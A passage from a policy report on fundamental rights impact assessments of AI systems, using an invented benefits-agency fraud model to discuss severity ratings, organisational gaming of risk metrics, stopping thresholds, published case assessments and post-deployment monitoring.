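| **Adequate standard of living** | 1,000 went without essentials, lost their home or suffered lasting damage to their health | Very high | Low |
| **Non-discrimination** | Minority claimants were 1.7 times as likely to have a payment held, and the agency has not explained why | High | Medium |
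| **Contesting a decision** | 2,400 of all 8,000 people with a hold got no reasons before their payment stopped | High | Medium, until everyone gets reasons |
| **Privacy** | The model uses records the agency already had, and an audit found no improper access | Low | Low |

Continuing the payments would remove most of the hardship, but the model would still select minority claimants more often. The predicted ratings are provisional until the agency measures the results of the change.

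Suppose a tax authority's chatbot slightly harms many more people than the holds do, by making 5 million people wait ten minutes longer for an answer. To compare the two using a single total for each, an assessor might give each six-week hold 50 points and each wait 0.1 points. The holds then total 200,000 points and the waits 500,000, so the chatbot appears two and a half times as harmful. If each wait gets 0.01 points instead, the waits total 50,000 and the holds appear four times as harmful. The ranking depends on whether a ten-minute wait is a five-hundredth or a five-thousandth as bad as six weeks without income, which nobody can establish.

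Rating the two impacts separately avoids this false precision. The severity of the holds is very high for one right, while the severity of the wait is low for each person, and the wait probably does not limit any right. The tax authority should still fix the delay, because it affects 5 million people, and should look for people who suffered more than a delay. If one user in 10,000 missed a filing deadline and received a fine they could not afford, that is a separate, serious impact on 500 people.

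Repetition can also make a slight harm serious. A person who waits an extra ten minutes every day loses about 60 hours a year. Gasiola and colleagues cite social media posts that each affect a user's mental health slightly but may do considerable harm together. The assessor should add up repeated effects on the same person before choosing a severity level.

### Whether rights can be quantified

Malgieri and Santos describe several legal scholars who reject the idea of measuring impacts on rights. Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave see fundamental rights as moral boundaries, not assets that can lose value. Mireille Hildebrandt argues that a right can be violated without identifiable harm. Measurement can also draw attention to money and health, which are easier to count than losses of privacy or freedom of expression.

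Courts already grade how serious an interference with a right is. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case about the retention of communications data, the EU's Court of Justice held that judges must measure this seriousness to decide whether a public interest justifies the interference. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 in compensation to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. The Commission could not have made the transfer lawful by offering that sum in advance. Grading is therefore useful for setting priorities and weighing justifications, but a low grade does not make an unlawful act lawful.

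Malgieri and Santos try to keep the strengths of both positions by separating four concepts. An infringement breaks a specific rule that protects a right. An interference is any effect on a right, from trivial to severe. A violation is an interference that a court would find unacceptable, and harm is its measurable damage to someone's life. In their privacy example, staring at someone in a crowd is a slight interference, filming them there is a greater one, and filming them through their living room window is greater still. An assessor can rank all three acts by severity, even though only some of them are violations.

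Assessors can grade seriousness as low, medium or high in three ways. The first is legal and includes how long the infringement lasts, whether it can be reversed and how many laws it breaks. The second is how serious society, the affected groups and individuals consider it. The third covers practical consequences such as lost income, time and well-being. In the benefits case, a claimant with savings who was never told why their benefits were put on hold has suffered little practical harm, but the legal grade would still show a problem.

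This approach has weaknesses, some of which Malgieri and Santos acknowledge. Biased media reports can distort how serious people think an infringement is, and before deployment the assessor has to guess who will be affected. Reversibility and the number of people affected appear under both the legal and the practical headings, so an assessor who added up the grades would count them twice. Malgieri and Santos say assessors should consider each interference as a whole, which reduces this problem but makes the result depend more on judgement.

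Gasiola and colleagues argue that quantification is compatible with fundamental rights if severity is considered first. They point out that the AI Act already works roughly this way. It bans some uses, such as most real-time facial recognition by police in public places, because they interfere so severely with rights, without first calculating how often harm occurs. For other uses, it weighs the expected risk against the system's purpose, and the benefits of regulation against its costs. They suggest assessing severity by ranking impacts according to how much they interfere with rights, which avoids putting a price on privacy or free expression.

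An obvious objection to balancing is that a company's costs should not count against a claimant's rent. But legislators have to sort AI systems into classes unless they intervene in every one, and Gasiola and colleagues read the Act as sorting them by weighing these factors. They argue that no purpose can outweigh the harm if a system affects the recognised core of a right, although a very low probability of harm might still justify strict regulation instead of a ban. This is a convincing account of how legislators classify thousands of systems, but it is less useful to an agency deciding what it owes one person, partly because the core of a right such as social security has no precise boundary.

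Assessors can also reason about rights without scores. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) proposes listing the situations where people will use a system, from general to specific, and working out which duties and rights each one affects. Where rights conflict, the assessor gives reasons for putting one first. A conclusion stands until someone finds a stronger reason against it. For example, the agency might conclude that strong evidence of fraud justifies a hold, reject that conclusion for a family with no other income, then accept the hold again if the family gets an emergency payment.

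Legal reasoning of this kind shows why the agency may or may not do something, which a rating cannot, so the agency should use it to decide what is acceptable. If the agency finds six unjustified impacts, severity ratings can then help it decide which to fix first.

### A decision tree for large platforms

*Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit for the Digital Services Act (DSA) that combines legal reasoning with ratings. The toolkit is a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. It is for the very large platforms and search engines that must assess their effects on fundamental rights, and for the independent auditors who check those assessments.

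The assessor first confirms that the DSA applies and describes the context. They then divide the platform into parts, such as its recommender system and content moderation, and identify who each part could affect. Under the toolkit, the assessor considers how a part of the platform could put someone in a vulnerable position, rather than labelling fixed groups as vulnerable. A politician from a sexual minority, for example, may be at greater risk during an election campaign.

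For each right, the assessor records whether the platform interferes with it and, using a proportionality test, whether the interference is justified. The assessor then rates the interference's severity, scope, duration and reversibility, along with practical effects such as financial loss. The assessor must also state materiality thresholds, the points beyond which an error or shortfall would affect the auditor's conclusions. Where relevant, these include separate thresholds for people in vulnerable positions, so that a good average does not hide a bad result for a small group.

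Recording every step lets an auditor who disagrees with a rating find the answer that led to it. Evidence that the toolkit works is still limited. Sekwenz and colleagues developed it through three workshops with 4, 11 and 20 experts, using scenarios about two invented users. Workshops like these can reveal confusing questions and disagreements between lawyers and engineers, but testing whether the ratings are reliable would require two teams to assess the same platform separately with its real data and compare their results.

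### How organisations can game a rating

An organisation that rates its own system has reasons to prefer a low result. Gasiola and colleagues call the manipulation of risk measurements "risk hacking". One way is to choose a convenient definition of the harmful event. In the benefits case, an eligible claimant has about a 0.17% chance of a held payment in any month and a 2% chance in a year. If the risk stays the same and each year is independent, the chance over ten years is about 18%. All three figures are correct, but the monthly one looks least alarming.

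An organisation can also avoid collecting enough data to detect harm. If it interviews 100 people after a hold and none has lost their home, it might report a probability of zero, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, or 120 of the 4,000 eligible people. A cautious assessor uses this upper limit until there is better evidence.

The AI Act also lets a provider take some systems on the high-risk list out of that category if the provider judges that they pose no significant risk. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights warns that a broad reading of this exception could create loopholes (FRA, 2025).

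Staff can still game an indicator after launch by improving the number without improving the condition it measures. Suppose the agency reports the share of payment holds longer than 14 days. An official could close a check on day 13 and immediately open another, so a 39-day hold would be recorded as three 13-day holds. The share of long holds would fall although the claimant waited just as long. Counting each person's total days without payment would reveal this.

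Several safeguards make gaming harder:

- Before launch, publish the indicators, the definition of each level and the results that would stop the system.
- Report probability under more than one definition, as Gasiola and colleagues recommend.
- Have two people rate each right separately, and publish any disagreement.
- Let managers tighten a threshold at any time, but require independent approval to loosen one.
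- Give an outside body the data and the authority to challenge the ratings.

The last safeguard is the most important, because an organisation can follow the others on paper and still choose weak thresholds. FRA argues that self-assessment works only when independent bodies with enough resources and expertise oversee it. CECU (2025) also calls for organisations to publish the results and for authorities to be able to act when an organisation does not comply.

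ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns against reducing the assessment to a checklist. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, also argues that a questionnaire is not enough and that the findings have to shape the system's design.

### Setting a stopping threshold

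A stopping threshold is useful only if the figure is available in time to act on it. Before the agency used the model, it wrongly held payments for 1,200 eligible people a year, or about 100 a month. Chance could easily move a monthly count up or down by 20, so a threshold of 150 a month would rarely cause a false alarm. With the model, the count is about 333 a month, far above the threshold.

But the agency doesn't learn that a claimant was eligible until the check ends, about six weeks after it starts. If the model launches on 1 January, the agency won't have the complete count for January until mid-March. By then, it will have held payments for about 800 eligible people, so it also needs an earlier warning. The total number of holds is available every day, and the model raises it from about 167 to 667 a month. The agency could pause the model when the monthly total passes 250 and investigate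 before holding more payments.

Some thresholds should be set at a single case. If a claimant becomes homeless after a hold, the agency should investigate immediately, without waiting for a statistical pattern. For each threshold, the agency should also name the person who can switch off the model, because a committee that meets every three months cannot respond in time.

### Four decisions

| Decision | When it is appropriate | In the benefits case |
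|---|---|---|
| **Do not deploy, or stop** | The law forbids the use, or no safeguard reliably prevents a grave impact | Abandon the model if the agency cannot use it without stopping payments |
| **Change the system or the process around it** | A change would remove or greatly reduce the impact | Keep paying during checks and send reasons first |
| **Deploy with monitoring** | The remaining impacts are low or justified, and the organisation can stop quickly | Start in a few offices with published thresholds |
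| **Provide remedy** | Harm has already happened | Pay arrears and late fees, correct records and help people who lost their homes |

An organisation may need several of these measures at once. The agency should change the process for new claims and monitor the results. It also has a duty to provide a remedy to people it has already harmed, even if it stops using the model.

Refusing to deploy has to be a real option, or the assessment can only adjust a decision managers have already made. CECU wants assessments to be able to halt a deployment, and ENNHRI argues that their main purpose should be to prevent violations. The AI Act also requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them after launch and, where necessary, suspend their use.

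To estimate what the change would cost, suppose the benefit is €200 a week and the agency spends six weeks checking 8,000 claims, half of which are wrong. Continuing to pay during the checks would send €4.8 million to people who are not entitled to it. Stopping the payments would withhold the same amount from people who are. Withholding the money does more harm, because the agency can later recover some of the overpayments in instalments, while families need money for food during those six weeks.

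### Why benefits to some do not cancel violations suffered by others

Suppose the model also helps the agency pay the other 196,000 eligible claimants one day sooner, saving 196,000 days of waiting. The 4,000 people with a six-week hold wait an extra 168,000 days in total. The agency could report a net saving of 28,000 days and call the model a success.

The calculation reaches a net gain by offsetting some claimants' losses against other claimants' gains. But a claimant who misses her rent isn't helped when someone else is paid earlier, and the agency owes each claimant their own entitlement. The assessment should record the benefits and who receives them in a separate column from the harm.

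Governments often trade people's interests against each other. Checking benefit claims, for example, delays payments to some honest people but protects the money that pays everyone else. Human rights law allows for this. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limit on a right must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim, be necessary and proportionate, and leave the essence of the right intact. Some rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no limits.

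Under the Council of Europe's HUDERIA, the team considers both whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks and whether its use is incompatible with human rights. The team should assess compatibility first, because a large enough benefit could otherwise make any violation look worthwhile.

The agency can probably justify asking some honest claimants for an extra document, because it cannot find wrong claims without checking some valid ones. It cannot justify the holds by citing faster payments for everyone else, because it could speed up those payments without stopping anyone's money. Preventing fraud is a better argument for the holds, but the agency would have to show that continuing to pay and recovering the money later would not work well enough. Even then, it would have to ensure that nobody went without food while an official checked the claim.

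## What published assessments measured and whether they changed anything

An outside body can challenge a severity rating only if it can see the assessment behind it, but many assessments stay private. According to CECU, for example, data protection impact assessments are often minimal, and organisations do not disclose them.

A well-known early assessment, by the consultancy BSR, covered a Google tool that recognises celebrities in images and video. Only a summary, from October 2019, is public. Google limited the tool to approved media and entertainment companies, let celebrities opt out, and said BSR's work had helped shape the product and its rules. BSR did the assessment before the release, so it could not measure the tool's effects on people.

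### Four assessments compared

Later assessments are more detailed. *An evidence-based methodology for human rights impact assessment (HRIA)* (Mantelero and Esposito, 2021) tests its method on a doll that talked with children and on a plan for a "smart" district in Toronto. Both projects had already ended, so the assessments relied on documents and could not influence either project.

*Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)* (Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues, 2025) presents cases from a project run by Catalonia's data protection authority, APDCAT. One case covers a planned platform that predicts which university students will drop out. The table compares these three assessments with Amsterdam's evaluation of Smart Check, its welfare fraud model. That evaluation focused mainly on bias and was narrower than a full HRIA.

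| Assessment | Rights covered | Outcome indicators | Data used | Who took part | What is public | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Talking doll** | Privacy and data protection, among others | None | Existing documents | The researchers | Research paper | Nothing; the product had ended |
| **Toronto district** | Privacy and data protection, among others | None | Existing documents | The researchers | Research paper | Nothing; the project had ended |
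| **Student drop-out platform** | Dignity, private life, data protection, non-discrimination | None | Description of the planned system | Data protection officers and other experts | Answers, ratings and safeguards | Fewer people can see predictions; no health data |
| **Amsterdam's Smart Check** | Mainly non-discrimination | Wrongly flagged applicants, by group | Past applications and a live pilot | City staff, outside advisers, a council of benefit recipients and advocates | Register entry; test results through journalists | Reweighted training data; pilot stopped |

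The four assessments are not a representative sample. One reports measured outcomes, and the other three rely on expert judgement. Alessandro Mantelero worked on all of those three and also wrote the European Commission's ethics note on the subject, so similarities between these documents are not independent support for the method.

### How the student drop-out assessment worked

The platform would combine students' school records, enrolment forms, university results and personal circumstances, such as whether they have a job. Tutors would use its predictions to decide whom to advise. The original design used three colours to show a student's risk of dropping out, and different dashboards showed the results to students, teachers, tutors and managers.

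The assessment led to several changes. The team removed the students' dashboard because a red label could cause stress. It limited teachers to combined results for their classes, so that they would not unconsciously stigmatise students with low predictions. Tutors kept access to individual predictions. The team also decided not to use health data about students with disabilities or special educational needs.

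The experts then rated each right before and after the safeguards:

| Right | Likelihood | Severity | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dignity** | Medium, unchanged | Medium, then low | Medium, then low |
| **Private life** | Very high, then high | Low, unchanged | Medium, unchanged |
| **Data protection** | High, then medium | Medium, unchanged | Medium, unchanged |
| **Non-discrimination** | High, then medium | Medium, unchanged | Medium, unchanged |

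The safeguards lowered one of the four overall ratings. The second set of ratings is a forecast, and the team reported that estimating the remaining risk was one of the hardest parts of the work.

Once a prototype exists, the universities could replace some of this judgement with measurement. They have records of earlier students, so they could run the model on a past year and count how many students it wrongly predicted would drop out, by sex, income and disability. If it wrongly flagged 12% of graduates with a disability and 6% of other graduates, that would be much better evidence on non-discrimination than a "medium" rating. Leaving health data out of the model doesn't rule out such a gap, because grades or interrupted studies may reveal a disability indirectly.

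Students could also have questioned the decision to remove their dashboard. Removing it may spare them anxiety, but a student who never sees a prediction can't point out that it is wrong. The assessment noted that the model would have no data on events such as the death of a close relative, and the student is the person most likely to supply that information.

Publishing the details lets readers find mistakes. In the Croatian edition, the yellow band covers probabilities from 20% to 60% and the red band starts at 50%. A student with a 55% risk would therefore fall into both, which a summary would probably have left out.

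### The Catalan authority's free tool

In October 2026 APDCAT turned the method into a free desktop program. According to *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026), the user describes the system, selects the rights it may affect, gives each right four ratings and adds safeguards. The program then recalculates the remaining risk and exports a report. It runs on Windows, macOS and Linux in Catalan, Spanish and English.

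The program follows the Catalan model, in which the four ratings are:

| Rating | What it records | Low | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability** | How likely the harm is | Unlikely or very unlikely | Very likely |
| **Exposure** | How much of the identified population the system could affect | Few or very few people | Almost everyone |
| **Gravity** | How seriously the harm limits people's rights | Minor | Serious or even irreversible |
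| **Effort** | How hard it is to overcome the harm | No real difficulty, such as time spent correcting a record | Impossible, such as after a death |

Probability and exposure determine likelihood, while gravity and effort determine severity. A final matrix combines likelihood and severity. Mantelero and colleagues chose four levels partly because an even-numbered scale has no middle option for undecided assessors to pick.

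All four ratings are judgements. The user can base them on measurements, but the model's template does not require a baseline or an outcome indicator. APDCAT says the results depend on what the organisation enters and that the organisation remains responsible for analysing them.

Exposure is especially open to interpretation. The invented benefits agency's model scores all 200,000 eligible claimants, and the agency wrongly holds payments for 4,000 of them. If "potentially affected" means everyone the model scores, exposure is very high. If it means only people whose payments are wrongly held, exposure is low, at 2%. The team in the student case used the first reading for non-discrimination and rated exposure very high because the algorithm would apply to every student. Two agencies with the same model could therefore choose opposite ends of the scale, so the agency should write both numbers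 beside the rating.

The tool could still help a small organisation that would otherwise have to design its own assessment. It can also record a second assessment in the same format, which makes changes easier to follow. APDCAT (2025) named Croatia and Brazil among the places that use the method as a reference, and the authority's working group has now tested it on five real cases. Wider use is not evidence that the ratings are accurate, but APDCAT could test their accuracy by comparing them with what happened after launch.

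### What large platforms report

The largest online platforms publish much longer risk reports under the Digital Services Act, the first of which appeared in November 2024. In March 2025, a coalition of civil society groups criticised these first reports for containing little about risks from the platforms' own design and little data on whether safeguards worked. CECU also describes the platforms' metrics as vague and their engagement with civil society as limited.

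Sekwenz and colleagues point out that the law does not settle which rights to prioritise or which indicators can credibly measure interference with them. A platform can therefore fill a report with figures about its own activity. Suppose it removes 2 million posts, users appeal against 100,000 removals and the platform restores 40,000 posts. The number of removals measures only what the platform did. The number of restored posts shows that it made at least 40,000 mistakes, but not how many wrongly removed posts had authors who never appealed. An independent check of a random sample of removals would give a better estimate of the total number of mistakes.

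OpenAI must comply for ChatGPT's search function by January 2027, but it may wait to publish the equivalent risk assessment until three months after it receives the auditor's report. The first group of platforms published about 15 months after their duties began. On the same timetable, OpenAI's report would appear around April 2028, and by then it may describe a version that few people still use.

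### Whether assessments change decisions

The student case is evidence that an assessment can change a design, but it comes from the people who did the assessment. They described the original plan, the discussion and the revised plan, but didn't compare the project with one that had no assessment. Some of the changes might have come from an ordinary data protection review, since the team did one too. Mantelero and colleagues say that assessments also changed the design in some other cases, which they left out for confidentiality, so readers can't check how large those changes were.

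Evidence from the Netherlands is less encouraging. For *Human rights in AI impact assessment*, Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab interviewed 15 people who developed or assessed AI in Dutch public bodies, in about 2023. Some worked in national institutions that were trying out IAMA, a Dutch questionnaire on human rights and algorithms. They found it useful for starting discussion of legal and ethical questions. But legal and privacy officers joined late, and the questionnaire took much longer than planned. Data scientists considered it vague, partly because it did not define bias with specific metrics.

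Teams struggled most with the questions that might have stopped a project. They did not know how to weigh an alternative's slightly lower effectiveness against its smaller effect on people's rights, and the process did not make clear who should decide this or how. In most of the cases that Skoric and colleagues examined, it was also not always clear who could approve an AI system or on what basis, so an assessment had little chance of changing the decision.

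The interviews show how assessments can fail, but not how often they do. The participants described their own workplaces, and the researchers did not compare projects with and without an assessment. The pilots were also an early trial, and the institutions may have improved since.

Amsterdam provides stronger evidence that measuring a system's errors can change a decision. The council of benefit recipients and advocates objected to Smart Check, but the city went ahead anyway. It stopped only after the live pilot produced poor results, by which time applicants had already gone through it.

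A regulator can also enforce the requirement to assess. In April 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok for launching a scheme in France and Spain that rewarded users for watching videos, without first assessing its risks. TikTok withdrew the scheme and in August made a binding commitment not to bring it back in the EU. The pressure came from the Commission's enforcement powers, so the case is weak evidence about the effect of voluntary assessments.

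None of these studies and cases has a comparison group. A public funder could create one by randomly choosing which AI projects get an independent assessment team and which follow the usual process. It could then compare how many projects in each group made major changes or stopped, and later how many people the systems harmed. If 30% of ordinary projects and 60% of independently assessed ones made major changes, the funder would need about 40 projects in each group to detect the difference reliably. The Dutch programme expected about 20 institutions to take part in 2023, which is too few for this test unless each contributed several projects.

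### Criticism of self-assessment and the replies

Critics' main objection to impact assessments is that organisations assess themselves. The research institute Data & Society argued in *Assembling Accountability* (2021) that an assessment creates accountability only if somebody outside the organisation can judge it and impose consequences. Access Now, a digital rights group, and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) have called for affected people to take part and for organisations to disclose more. CECU wants affected people to be involved from the start and to have real influence over decisions.

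The Catalan cases support the criticism about participation. The published process has four steps: an internal analysis, a discussion with a specialist, a group discussion among experts from the participating organisations, and a final internal review. None of these steps includes the people affected. In one case, a company assessed a tool that ranks employees by their suitability for a vacancy. The questionnaire had a question about which stakeholders to involve besides the people affected, with civil society groups and journalists as examples. The company named its own evaluation teams and legal department, though it had shared information with workers' representatives.

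Mantelero and colleagues report that experienced people can complete a first round of assessment in two or three meetings of three hours each. Politecnico di Torino's *FRIA model* (2025) likewise concludes that a well-designed assessment does not impose an excessive burden, which is the usual objection. Three such meetings would take a team of five 45 working hours. The estimate of two or three meetings comes from the method's developers and leaves out surveys, tests on real cases and interviews with affected people. The Dutch teams, who had less experience, needed far longer than they had planned. The estimate shows that a discussion among experts is manageable, but not that nine hours is enough to find out how a system affects people.

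Organisations also argue that the work should be proportionate to the risk, and they have a point. Skoric and colleagues considered Mantelero and Esposito's earlier method too demanding for small AI projects, and some of their interviewees said more checks would slow development. A library that uses AI to suggest opening hours does not need a survey of 4,000 people. The benefits agency can't use the same argument, because it can stop the money people need for food. The worst plausible harm should determine how much evidence an organisation collects, not the size of its team or the price of the software.

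Confidentiality can justify withholding part of an assessment, but rarely all of it. Full publication could expose personal data, security weaknesses or, in the benefits case, details that help people avoid fraud checks. The Digital Services Act lets platforms remove sensitive material from the public version, but they must give regulators the complete report and explain the removals. The benefits agency could similarly publish its error rates and safeguards while keeping the model's exact threshold private. APDCAT's program runs entirely on the user's computer and sends nothing to the authority, which protects confidential data but means nobody outside the organisation sees the result unless the organisation shares it.

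Clearer rules would help with some of these problems, and FRA has called for clear, consistent guidance on fundamental rights impact assessments. But guidance can't fix weak participation if the organisation can ignore it. CECU notes that the Catalan method has no specific guidance on public participation, and that the Dutch one needs a facilitator to avoid superficial answers.

### Monitoring after deployment

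An assessment made before launch contains predictions that somebody has to compare with what happens. Some tools already allow for this. *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* (Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, 2025) tests the FRIAct method on an AI system named LoanLens. MediaLaws' *FRIAct* page offers one version of the tool for use before deployment and another for use afterwards, along with a completed questionnaire. A second questionnaire is useful only if it contains new evidence, so the organisation has to assign someone in advance to take the measurements.

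The invented benefits agency could divide the work like this:

| What to review | Who reviews it | How often | What triggers a new assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Payment holds, including wrongful ones** | A manager outside the team that runs the model | Monthly | The figure passes its published limit and a one-off error does not explain it |
| **Gaps between groups** | A statistician and an equality officer | Quarterly; yearly for small groups | A gap is too large to be chance and the agency cannot justify it |
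| **Reasons given and appeals** | Legal staff | Quarterly | Claimants repeatedly get no reasons, or appeals reveal the same mistake several times |
| **Hardship during holds** | An independent survey organisation and a paid panel of claimants | Twice a year | People report a serious harm that the first assessment did not cover |
| **Model version, threshold and data** | The agency's engineers, using the supplier's change log | Before every change | The model gets a new data source, prediction target, threshold or group of claimants |
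| **Laws, benefit rules and connected systems** | The lead assessor | Yearly and when rules change | A change affects who may have a payment held or what a hold does to them |

Small groups need a longer period because their quarterly figures vary widely. If the agency wrongly holds payments for 2% of a group of 2,000 people each year, it would expect about ten cases a quarter, but chance could easily produce four or sixteen.

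Each review then has four steps:

1. The reviewer compares the new figure with the baseline, the benchmark and the prediction in the original assessment.
2. If people are at risk, the person responsible pauses the model or the payment holds immediately, without waiting for a new assessment.
3. If there is a trigger, the lead assessor reopens the assessment within a fixed time, such as 30 days. The new assessment covers every right that the change could affect, including rights that the first one rated low.
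4. The agency publishes the figure, the decision and the reason for it, even when it decides to change nothing.

The claimants' panel should also be able to request a new assessment. Otherwise, only the agency's staff could reopen a question they had already answered.

### A checklist for judging someone else's assessment

A journalist, a regulator or a claimants' organisation can use these questions on an assessment it did not write:

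| Question | Good sign | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Does it cover the whole decision?** | It includes what happens to people after the system selects them | It covers only the software |
| **When did the team do it?** | Before the contract or launch, with later updates | After managers had already committed to the system |
| **Who did it, and who paid?** | It names the assessors and an outside reviewer with access to the data | It gives only a department's name |
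| **Whom did the team consult?** | It describes what affected people said and what the team did about it | It lists "stakeholders" who all work for the organisation |
| **What did the team measure?** | Outcomes for people, with a baseline, numerators and denominators | Accuracy, speed or ratings without evidence |
| **Are the groups visible?** | Separate results, with the number of people in each group | One average, or "no bias found" without a test |
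| **What is missing?** | A list of data the team could not get, and why | No limits mentioned |
| **How did it reach its ratings?** | Definitions that another team could apply | An overall score that combines different rights |
| **What changed?** | Specific changes, with dates and people responsible | Promises to "monitor" or "raise awareness" |
| **Could it have stopped the system?** | It names who could refuse, and under what conditions | It considers only how to deploy |

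A well-written account of the method doesn't make up for missing data on the people most at risk, so readers shouldn't judge an assessment by adding up its strengths. A reader with little time should start with what the team measured and what changed. If the organisation says the evidence is confidential, the reader can ask which independent body has seen the full version and whether that body had the power to object.
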